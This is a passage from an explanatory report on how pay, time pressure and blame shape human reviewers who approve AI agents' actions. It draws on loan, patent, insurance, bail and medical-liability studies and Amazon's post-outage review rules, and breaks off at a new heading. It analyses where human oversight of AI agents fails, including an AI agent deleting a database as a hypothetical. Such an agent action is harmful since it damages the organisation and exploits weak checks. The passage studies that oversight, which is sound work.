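Faults were common in all of these experiments. The AI gave the wrong answer on a quarter of the mazes, so if a check finds 80% of its mistakes, a 50-cent reward makes the average check worth 0.25 × 0.8 × 50 cents, or 10 cents. At a fault rate of 0.5%, the same reward makes a check worth 0.2 cents. A check in the maze experiment was also worth 0.2 cents when the reward was one cent, so the lower fault rate cancels the fifty-fold increase in the reward.

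A target such as 80% accuracy would be useless at that fault rate, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time. Paying for each correct decision also sets the wrong threshold. A reviewer who earns the same for a correct approval as for a correct block earns the most by blocking only actions that are more likely than not to be faulty. In the earlier example, the organisation wanted reviewers to block at a 1% probability of a fault, and a reviewer with no bonus blocked at 17%. A flat accuracy bonus that outweighed the reviewer's other concerns would make them more lenient by moving their threshold towards 50%.

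The visual search experiments showed that when targets are rare, people set a higher threshold for reporting one, even without a bonus. They also tend to give up searching sooner, because so many searches find nothing. Payoffs should at least be able to lower the reporting threshold. If a missed fault costs the organisation 100 times as much as a wrong block, a catch should earn the reviewer about 100 times as much as a correct approval.

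In *Homo economicus in visual search* (2009), Vidhya Navalpakkam, Christof Koch and Pietro Perona paid people to look for objects in cluttered scenes. They varied how often the target appeared and how much people gained by finding it or lost by missing it. A large enough reward or penalty made up for the target's rarity. But in the later experiments, which used graded rewards, frequency outweighed reward when the two conflicted, perhaps because the rewards weren't unequal enough. It is unclear whether payoffs would work as well on someone clicking through permission prompts, who may not think of themselves as searching for anything.

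Reviewers can also game large rewards for catching faults. A reviewer who earned $5 for every fault blocked and lost nothing for a wrong block would do best to block everything, so the organisation has to deduct money for wrong blocks. To do this, it must find out which blocked actions were safe as well as which approved actions were faulty.

Experimenters know the right answer to every item because they built the maze or took the statement from a labelled database. An organisation usually has to wait to see what happens. If a reviewer approves deleting branches that a colleague still needs, someone will probably complain within days, in time to adjust that month's bonus. But if the reviewer approves an email that discloses a customer's details to the wrong person, nobody may ever find out. To reward care with actions like the email, the organisation would first have to pay someone else to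 check them.

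## What happens when reviewers are measured on speed and volume?

An organisation can count a reviewer's decisions without knowing which of them were right, so a throughput metric (a measure of speed or volume, such as approvals per hour) is much easier to use than a measure of care. In Skitka's flight task, people who had to answer for their speed checked less, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that people paid for speed will also check less. Loan officers, patent examiners and insurance doctors have worked under throughput metrics for years, and researchers can sometimes find out how these reviewers' decisions turned out.

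If reviewers approve more AI actions when measured on speed and volume, the reason may be that they have less time for each one. They may instead have as much time as before but earn more by finishing sooner. Or individual reviewers may not have changed, and the employer may have kept the fast ones and lost the slow ones. The cause matters because allowing more time would help a rushed reviewer, but not one who is paid to hurry, and it wouldn't bring back a careful reviewer who has left.

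### Loan officers paid by volume

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, had 206 loan officers from Indian banks judge real applications for small-business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. The officers, who had a median of ten years' experience, made more than 14,000 decisions in sessions of about an hour. Each session had six files: four repaid loans, one defaulted loan, and one application the lender had rejected. The officers weren't told about this mix.

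The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each officer for each session. Under baseline pay, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that wasn't, and 10 rupees for declining a loan. Under volume pay, an officer earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether or not the loan was repaid, and nothing for declining. Under a third scheme, an officer earned 50 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, lost 100 for approving one that wasn't, and earned nothing for declining.

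| Pay scheme | Applications approved | Good loans turned down | Defaulting loans turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72% | 22% | 28% |
| Volume | 84% | 13% | 19% |
| Penalty for bad loans | 69% | 25% | 39% |

Officers on volume pay rejected fewer loans, and the rejection rate fell by nine percentage points for both bad and good ones. They became more lenient overall but no worse at telling good loans from bad. They read about as much of each file as officers on baseline pay, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop. In the terms used for human gates, volume pay seems to have raised their blocking threshold more than it reduced their verification effort.

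The penalty scheme made officers more discerning. They rejected 11 percentage points more of the defaulting loans and only three points more of the good ones. They also read more, especially when they had to pay 3 rupees to open each extra section of a file, because careful reading was worth up to ten times as much as on baseline pay. On baseline pay, an officer earns 80 rupees for approving all six files and would earn 100 with perfect judgement. Under the penalty scheme, approving everything earns nothing and perfect judgement earns 200.

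Selection can't explain these differences, because the same officers worked under different pay schemes. Time can't explain them either, because the sessions were equally long and officers could finish early or late, so pay is the remaining explanation. The effect on overall approvals, about eight percentage points after adjustment, is statistically well established. The evidence on defaulting loans is weaker because each session included only one.

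Under volume pay, officers still declined about one application in six, even though they would have earned the most by approving everything. Cole and colleagues suggest that concern for their careers and reputations kept them from doing so. On baseline pay, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort read 45% more sections than one at the 25th percentile, a bigger difference than the 23% increase from the penalty scheme. A metric that gradually drove out the most thorough officers could therefore do more damage than one that made everyone hurry a little.

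The benefit of the penalty scheme depended on paying officers promptly. When officers had to wait three months for their money, they no longer bought more information than officers on baseline pay. With human gates, an organisation may need months to discover that an approval was a mistake, so a deduction from next year's bonus may have little influence on what a reviewer reads today.

### A bank that rewarded fast decisions

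Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied a pilot at one of the largest American commercial banks that changed the pay of officers making real loans. In 2005, to encourage officers to seek out new business, the bank cut the fixed salaries of about half of its small-business loan officers in New England by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly the officer reached a decision.

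The bank chose the officers based on which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. The selection wasn't random, but the groups' applications and decisions had looked alike in 2004. Agarwal and Ben-David used more than 30,000 applications to compare how each group changed between the two years.

Officers on the bonus made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. Decisions came about three days sooner, in a process that normally took around 40 days. The number and quality of applications barely changed, so the growth came from approving more of them and lending more on each. These officers lent more than the customer had requested in 17% of their loans, compared with about 3.5% for other officers.

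Among borrowers whose loan officers were on the bonus, 5.2% fell at least 90 days behind within a year, compared with 4.2% of other borrowers. After adjustment for other differences, the increase was 1.2 percentage points from a base of 4.3%. That increase is an average over all the loans, including those the bank would have made without the bonus. If those loans still defaulted at 4.3%, the extra loans must have defaulted at about 9%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because lending people more than they asked for also raised the risk.

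The approved loans looked as safe as before, judged by their credit scores and the officers' own average risk ratings. But credit scores now counted for nearly twice as much in the officers' decisions, and the officers' own ratings, which partly reflected interviews with the customer, counted for about two thirds less. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers were ignoring bad signs that didn't show up in the numbers. A reviewer of AI actions could similarly approve whatever passes the automated tests, even when something about the request seems odd.

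Defaults rose even though the bank had safeguards. Officers lost their eligibility for the bonus if a later review found that more than 5% of their approvals were unsatisfactory. A branch manager, whose pay didn't depend on the officers' bonuses, also sat on the committee that approved each loan. The bank's risk managers noticed the increase after about a year, and the bank went back to fixed salaries.

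Selection is an unlikely explanation because officers couldn't switch between the two pay systems and the study compared the same people over time. It is harder to rule out a lack of time, since looking for customers could have left officers fewer hours to read applications, but they found so few new customers that they probably didn't spend long looking. Pay is the most likely cause, though the study can't show how much of the effect came from the reward for speed, which made up only a quarter of the pay formula.

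### Patent examiners who get less time

Promotions at the US Patent Office come close to an experiment on the effect of review time alone. Examiners decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough for a patent. With each promotion, the office cuts the time it allows them per application by roughly 10 to 15%. For inventions in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

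Patent law gives rushed examiners a reason to approve applications. An examiner must grant a patent unless they can set out grounds for rejecting it, and granting requires almost no written justification. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes especially long because the examiner has to find several earlier documents and explain why an expert would have combined them.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or 10.3 points higher after the researchers accounted for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

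When a patent examiner's grant rate jumps on promotion, the most likely explanation is a change in how that examiner reviews, so the jump is close to a direct measurement of reviewer drift. The examiner is the same person, and the written standard for a patent stayed essentially the same. Examiners also don't get easier cases when they are promoted, because supervisors assign most applications within a technical group at random. With AI code on GitHub, by contrast, approvals may have risen partly because the code got better.

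However, grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell if the examiner stayed at the same grade, whereas habit or boredom might have produced a steady decline in scrutiny. At grade 14, where examiners often stay for years, their grant rate from the ninth year on was more than five percentage points lower than when they arrived. Examiners seem to have learned to find grounds for rejection, until the next promotion left them less time to do it. These estimates come mostly from examiners who stayed at a grade for a while, so they may not describe those who rose quickly.

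Simply comparing junior and senior examiners would not have revealed this. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had earlier found that examiners with more years in the job granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman attribute that pattern largely to promotions and to differences between people hired in different periods, though it could easily be mistaken for growing complacency. An organisation whose experienced reviewers approve more should therefore check whether it has also given them bigger workloads.

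Nobody knows which applications deserved a patent, so to judge whether the extra patents were bad ones, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. On average, 44% of the patents had succeeded at both foreign offices, but those an examiner granted at grade 14 were seven percentage points less likely to have done so than those granted at grade 7. Promoted examiners also relied less on obviousness in their rejections, and found a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted. These results suggest that promoted examiners searched less, whereas volume pay in the Indian experiment seems mainly to have changed the officers' threshold.

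Pay is a less likely explanation because the bonus structure stayed the same across grades, and pay rises within a grade didn't come with similar jumps in grants. Selection doesn't fit either, because the study follows individuals, and the examiners promoted fastest tended to grant fewer patents than their colleagues. Lighter supervision is a more serious alternative, since the last two promotions let examiners sign off more of their own work. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision.

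Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as examiners at grade 7, the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. In a proposal for The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, they recommend giving examiners more time, particularly those in the higher grades.

### Insurance doctors who signed in batches

In all three of these cases, the fast option was to approve, but in health insurance it can be to deny. The insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX, which checked whether the test or treatment in each claim was on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. In 2023, ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

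One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, or about one every ten seconds if she did nothing else for 350 working hours. A former Cigna doctor described signing in bulk: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records at all, so giving them more time would have achieved little.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so the denials concerned only who would pay.

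Cigna's incentives resembled the checking inequality, but with most of the loss falling on someone else. Former executives said a full review could cost a few hundred dollars, which was often more than the claim was worth, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay such bills. Denying claims in bulk avoided both costs. A wrong denial cost the company little unless the patient fought it, and Cigna predicted in an internal document that only 5% would appeal. For one nerve test, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

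Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one patient who did appeal. Cigna had refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency, and it rejected his appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

According to the former employees, the company designed a process in which doctors signed off on cases instead of reviewing them. This was probably not reviewer drift, as no one has shown that these doctors once read the files and gradually stopped. They received monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared, but the scorecards can hardly have caused them to skip records that the system never showed them.

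Rucker and Armstrong's later report, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, shows more clearly how speed targets may have affected doctors who had files to read. Debby Day, a former medical director, said her managers cared more about speed than about being right. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. An extract on the research blog beSpacific adds that she read studies and patients' records before deciding and cleared fewer cases than many of her peers. To deny a request, a doctor only had to paste in wording a nurse had prepared.

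Day also alleged that review speed helped determine raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, while Cigna said it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors. If her account is accurate, all three explanations could apply at once: doctors had little time for each case, they could earn more by going faster, and Cigna threatened to fire at least one for being slow. But this is one person's dispute with her employer, and there is no comparison group to separate the causes.

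The courts haven't settled the matter. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using the algorithm to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". By then, a judge had narrowed the case. He accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs couldn't sue over PXDX because it hadn't denied their claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The two sides were still exchanging evidence on 24 August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the lawyers had agreed to coordinate their questioning of witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut.

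### Contractors paid to say no

In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began testing a programme in six states that gives companies a financial incentive to refuse requests for treatment. Under the programme, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for certain procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some nerve-stimulator implants. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. A licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request.

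Suppose a contractor's share is 10% and a procedure costs $8,000. A refusal that stands earns the contractor $800, and an approval earns nothing. This gives the contractor a reason to refuse doubtful requests even if nobody is in a hurry. Volume pay similarly gave the Indian loan officers a reason to accept doubtful applications. Doctors can resubmit a request, and the quality measures may offset some of the incentive. The contractor also may not pass the incentive on to its clinicians, who may be on a fixed salary.

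At both Cigna and WISeR, the human's job is to confirm a refusal, so a clinician who stops checking the software's recommendations would refuse too much care. A programmer who stops checking an agent's commands also agrees with the machine, but the result is too many approvals. An insurer that looked only for rising approvals would therefore miss the problem.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that government agencies may make a similar mistake by relying on human review while holding staff to productivity targets. He cites his own research, in which AI tools that gave people direct answers were associated with growing reliance on the tools, and people then missed even obvious errors. But that research is about how the tools are designed, so his argument about targets is still a plausible opinion.

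### More code than people can read

AI is also changing reviewers' workloads without anyone setting a new target. A programmer who spends two hours a day reviewing ten changes has 12 minutes for each. If coding agents double the number of changes and the review time stays the same, that falls to six minutes. Patent examiners face the same kind of cut, but theirs is written into a schedule.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed data from more than 10,000 developers. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), it reported that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, and that the average pull request was 154% larger. Review time rose by 91%, and bugs per developer rose by 9%.

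These review times mostly measure how long a change takes to get through review, including the hours when nobody is looking at it, so longer times don't necessarily mean that people are reading more carefully. If a team merged twice as many changes and each was two and a half times as large, its reviewers would have five times as much code to read. They would almost certainly spend less time on each line, even if every change took longer to get approved.

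The rise in bugs is weak evidence of worse reviewing. Developers who produce more code will probably produce more bugs, and the number of bugs per change may even have fallen. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from other teams in ways that affect both figures. The GitHub reviews that Yu and colleagues studied are also inconclusive, because a growing backlog was only one possible reason for the rise in approvals.

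None of this evidence separates the effect of too little time from the effects of pay or selection. Few companies publish how they reward reviewers. A developer whose bonus depends on shipping features has a reason to approve a colleague's change quickly even when there is plenty of time. It would help to know how many minutes reviewers spend with a change open, and whether the same reviewer misses more planted faults on busy days.

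### The case for measuring speed

Delay can cost more than a check saves. In the earlier example, checking an action took $3 of effort and prevented an average loss of $20. If each request also leaves a programmer who costs $60 an hour idle for half an hour, the wait costs $30 and the organisation would be better off without the check. If the wait is two minutes, it costs $2 and the check is still well worth doing. A company can't tell whether its checks are worthwhile unless it considers waiting times.

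People are also tempted to avoid slow reviews. Many Claude Code users already start sessions in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and employees whose reviewers take half a day to respond will probably look for a similar workaround.

Volume pay had some benefits in the bank studies. In the Indian experiment, it led officers to approve 87% of the good loans, up from 78%, and the share of correct decisions was almost the same under all three schemes (64 or 65%). The lender's profit per application didn't fall significantly. At the American bank, fewer approved customers withdrew their applications, perhaps partly because they got an answer sooner. Pushing reviewers to approve more often can be sensible when most cases are good and a bad one does limited damage, but it makes much less sense when one bad approval could delete a company's database.

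A long wait doesn't mean that the reviewer is being careful. Patent applicants may wait several years for a decision, but an examiner spends an average of only 19 hours on the application. An organisation has to measure its queues to shorten them, but it could shorten most of them a great deal without reducing the time spent on checking, for example by hiring more reviewers or sending requests to whoever is free.

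Reviewers without a target may also make less effort. The Indian loan officers varied widely in how much they read on the same baseline pay, and older officers, who had less to gain from impressing their employers, tended to read less. Without any record of output, a manager would struggle to tell whether a reviewer took an hour because the case was difficult or because they put off starting it.

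Records of speed can also expose careless approval. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared, and outsiders know that the doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per case only because of the company's internal figures. The same log can be used to set speed targets or to flag reviews that were impossibly fast.

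## Who is blamed for a bad decision, and how does that shape approvals?

Reviewers with no speed target or bonus can still have a reason to approve, because people notice some mistakes much sooner than others. The table shows what usually follows each decision when a programmer is waiting for an AI agent to finish and a colleague reviews the agent's requests.

| Decision | Who notices? | How soon? | Cost to the reviewer |
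|---|---|---|---|
| Right approval | Usually nobody | It never comes up | Only the effort of checking |
| Wrong approval | Whoever the action harms, if they can trace it | Days or months later, or never | Possibly serious, but often shared |
| Right block | The programmer who has to wait | Within minutes | A complaint, and thanks only if the danger was obvious |
| Wrong block | The programmer who has to wait | Within minutes | A complaint, and perhaps a reputation for being difficult |

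A reviewer faces a blame asymmetry when a wrong approval hurts them more or less than a wrong block or a delay. Responsibility for a delay is easy to assign because the request is sitting in one person's queue. When a wrong approval is discovered months later, the reviewer can blame the agent that proposed the action, the vendor that sold the agent, or the manager who gave them 200 requests a day. Some of this blame may be fair, but being able to shift it still leaves the reviewer with less to lose from a wrong approval.

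Reviewers can be blamed almost as much for correctly blocking an action as for wrongly blocking one, because the two decisions look alike at the time. If a reviewer stops an agent from deleting shared branches, the branches remain, and the programmer mostly remembers the delay.

In the earlier threshold example, only wrong blocks cost the reviewer $20. Suppose instead that every block costs them $20 and a missed fault still costs them $100 on average. To minimize their own costs, they should then block only when the chance of a fault is above 20% (20/100), up from 17%. If the vendor takes half the blame for a missed fault, the reviewer's cost falls to $50 and the threshold rises to 40%. If the reviewer's cost falls below $20, blocking costs them more than approving, even when they are certain that the action is faulty. Most people would still block it out of conscience, but their incentives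 would favor approving it.

### When everyone sees the bad approvals

Critics of drug regulators often describe the opposite problem, excessive caution. When an approved drug injures people, journalists can find the patients and ask who signed the approval, but people who die because a life-saving drug was delayed rarely know that they could have had it. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for another trial before approving a drug.

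Judges who set bail are in a similar position. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models a judge who cares only about public criticism. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the release looks like a mistake, but if the judge sets bail that the defendant can't pay, nobody can show that the defendant would have behaved well if released.

Albright also cites a finding by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang that judges become harsher after the police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, even though that arrest is not evidence about the person now in front of them. The judges may have feared similar headlines about themselves, but the news could also have made them more worried about crime in general.

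Whether blame makes reviewers too lenient or too strict therefore depends on which of their mistakes other people see. For example, if an agent deleted a company's customer database and everyone there knew who had approved the deletion, the other reviewers would probably refuse a lot of harmless commands the following week, even if they had been too lenient before.

### A recommendation as cover

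A machine's recommendation can also change how much blame a person expects. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Judges could already ask for the risk level, which came from a checklist that gave points for things such as missed court dates. The law didn't change the checklist. Judges made each decision in a few minutes by phone, and could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

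Albright used this change to test two theories. If a recommendation affects judges only by informing them, this one should have had no effect, because they already had the risk levels. If it also gives them someone else to blame, they should have become more lenient. For example, suppose that anyone given money bail stays in jail, and that a judge expects ten times as much criticism for a released defendant's crime as for a detention. The judge will require money bail when the risk of a crime is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the criticism for a released defendant's crime, the cut-off rises to 20%.

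In data on about 131,000 cases, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to high-risk defendants after the law took effect. Some of this rise may have come from another part of the law, which required officials to tell judges the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Judges learned almost nothing new from the risk level of people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, yet leniency toward them also rose by about 15 percentage points.

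This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Albright didn't measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may have followed the recommendation because the legislature evidently wanted more releases, or because they had to give a few words of explanation only when they disagreed.

If the cover explanation is right, the direction of the effect depends on what the machine recommends. In Kentucky, the recommendations pushed judges towards release, which may have offset some excessive caution. An AI agent's request is in effect a recommendation to approve, so it would push a reviewer towards approval, which may already be the less risky choice for them. But a separate automated check that recommended blocking would give the reviewer cover to block, which could help a reviewer who dreads the programmer's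 complaint.

Reviewers who follow the machine more often don't necessarily make worse decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. If a company's reviewers were as bad at choosing what to block, pressure to agree with the machine would improve their decisions.

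### What jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments with mock jurors measure blame more directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

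*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. A higher rating in the table means less blame.

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
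| Non-standard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, doctors' ratings were 1.22 points higher when they followed the AI's advice, whichever dose they gave, but only 0.68 points higher when they gave the standard dose. Doctors who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice got better ratings than those who gave the standard dose against it. Both findings would encourage a doctor to go along with the AI.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the four ratings come in the same order as before. But the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier difference. This suggests that the size of the effect is uncertain. It doesn't show that Americans have become less impressed by medical AI, because the later survey worded the question differently.

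The same researchers surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide such cases. The doctors were more forgiving overall. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, they gave the fictional doctor an average rating of 6.03 for accepting the advice and 5.31 for rejecting it.

These ratings apply only after something has gone wrong. A doctor who is confident that the AI is mistaken can still lower their risk of being sued by overruling it, because the patient is then less likely to be harmed. Tobia and colleagues also point out that the AI's advice was correct in the cases where doctors rejected it. Participants may have judged those doctors more harshly because they knew in hindsight that the AI was right.

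Radiologists seem to face a similar penalty. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people hypothetical lawsuits, including one against a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

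In that case the AI's agreement protected the radiologist only slightly, while its disagreement hurt them a lot. For someone reviewing an agent's actions, the closest equivalent is an automated check that marks some requests as dangerous. A reviewer would expect more blame if they approved a marked request and it went wrong, so they would be more willing to block it. They could also expect slightly less blame for approving a faulty request that the check had passed. Both effects push them to follow the check, which makes their own review less useful.

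Information about the AI's mistakes weakened this effect. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third among those told how often the AI wrongly reported that a scan was clear. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. If an organisation told its managers how often its automated check is wrong, reviewers might find it safer to disagree with the check, but shared mistakes would also be easier to excuse.

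Blame also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up experiment, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. When the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that they hadn't met their duty of care. When the radiologist had read it once before and once after, 74 of 140 (53%) found the same. Co-author Grayson Baird warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

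The second reading partly excuses the radiologist, who found nothing in it. That protection could encourage real care, since a reviewer who has to form an opinion first can't just copy the machine's. It could also encourage procedures that mostly look careful, because a reviewer who ticked a box saying "I reviewed this independently" might get some of the same protection without reading anything.

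None of these studies observed real doctors changing their decisions to avoid blame. The participants read short stories and did not hear the opposing experts who usually testify at a trial. An engineer who approves a bad command is also more likely to answer to a manager than to a jury, and the manager may know much more about the system than a jury would.

### More blame than the machine

A person who shares a decision with a machine can get more of the blame when both make mistakes. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal accidents in cars with two drivers, either of which could be a person or a machine. In some cases, the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to step in. Participants blamed these drivers about equally when both were people or both were machines, but when one was a person and the other a machine,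 they consistently blamed the machine less.

This and the idea that AI reduces the blame people get can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Tobia and colleagues compared doctors who had the AI's agreement with doctors who didn't, while Awad and colleagues compared a person with the machine in the same accident. A reviewer who approves an agent's proposal may get less blame than if the idea had been their own, but still more than the agent does.

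A driver's failure to step in resembles a wrong approval, so this result should lead reviewers to check more, if they know they can't blame the machine for everything. But participants also blamed drivers who stepped in unnecessarily and caused a death, which is like a reviewer blocking a security fix that turned out to be urgent. Fear of that outcome would make reviewers more likely to approve, although most blocks do far less harm.

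Blame may also fall on a person who could have done little to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009, along with news coverage of them. Elish argues that people often assign responsibility for such failures to a human who had limited control over the system. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

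A person who approves an agent's actions could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. Suppose a reviewer sees only a command and the agent's one-line explanation, and can't find out which files the command will change. If the command destroys something, the log will show that the reviewer approved it. The vendor and the company that bought the agent can both point out that a person was in charge.

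Holding this reviewer responsible would do little to make them check, because checking rarely helps. In the earlier example, a check found 80% of faults and was worth $20 to the organisation. If the display is so poor that a check finds only 2% of faults, a check that costs $3 is worth only 50 cents, even to a reviewer who would personally bear the whole $5,000 loss. They would do better to refuse every unfamiliar command or find another job. They would also have a reason to hide mistakes, which is one argument for protecting people who report errors.

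*When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes an extreme case of responsibility without control, based on research at a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. An AI system decided on each loan, and loan officers had to justify its decisions to customers but couldn't overrule them. The system might reject someone with a steady income and no open loans, giving "unstable financial situation" as its reason.

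Many officers were afraid to admit that they didn't understand the system. They hid its role and gave customers familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history, that may have had nothing to do with the decision. Some customers noticed the officers' uncertainty and moved to other banks. These officers weren't reviewers, since they couldn't block anything. But a reviewer who can block in theory but lacks the time or information to do it might give the same kind of explanation when asked about an approval.

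### Does a senior engineer's signature help?

A common response to bad approvals is to require a more senior person to sign off. In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) says the newspaper attributed the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology.

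In a public statement, Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports describe a broader set of temporary rules. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says that internal documents set out stricter reviews for changes to about 335 critical systems over three months. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that engineers had to record each change in an internal tool, pass automated checks and have two people review the change. Treadwell described the aim as adding "controlled friction".

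These events can't show whether naming an approver makes people more careful. The company disputes that the senior sign-off rule exists, and nobody has published figures on faults before and after the reset. Even if outages fell, it would be hard to tell why, because the second reviewer, the paperwork and the automated checks all began at the same time, and engineers may have made fewer changes while the rules were in force.

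The outages show some limits of requiring senior approval. The worst, on 5 March, reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders, and internal documents attributed it to a change that someone had deployed without going through the formal approval process. Naming a senior approver doesn't help if the change never reaches them. In the wiki incident, a senior engineer who knew the system might have recognised the bad advice, but one who checked it against the same outdated wiki would have thought it was correct.

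Reviewers' time is also limited. If a senior engineer signs for eight colleagues who each make five AI-assisted changes a day, spending 15 minutes on each change would take ten hours. The senior engineer becomes answerable for all 40 changes without getting the time to read them. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. It is unclear how many of those people reviewed code.

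Naming an approver could still help where nobody felt responsible before and the approver has the time, skill and authority to refuse. But the name alone may not be enough, because reading that they were responsible didn't make people in the hiring experiment check significantly more.

Elish's question about who absorbs the blame also applies to Amazon's account of its incidents. The company attributed the wiki incident to "user error", though it conceded that its systems had let the error spread too far. It had used the same phrase for a December 2025 outage that the Financial Times linked to Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, "not AI".

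That explanation may be accurate, since people do misconfigure access controls. However, Amazon sells AI coding tools and wants its own engineers to use them, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that blame a person. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that a document for the March meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the outages, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. An engineer who expects this kind of explanation has a reason to be careful with AI tools, but also a reason not to mention using them.

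### Two reviewers can be worse than one

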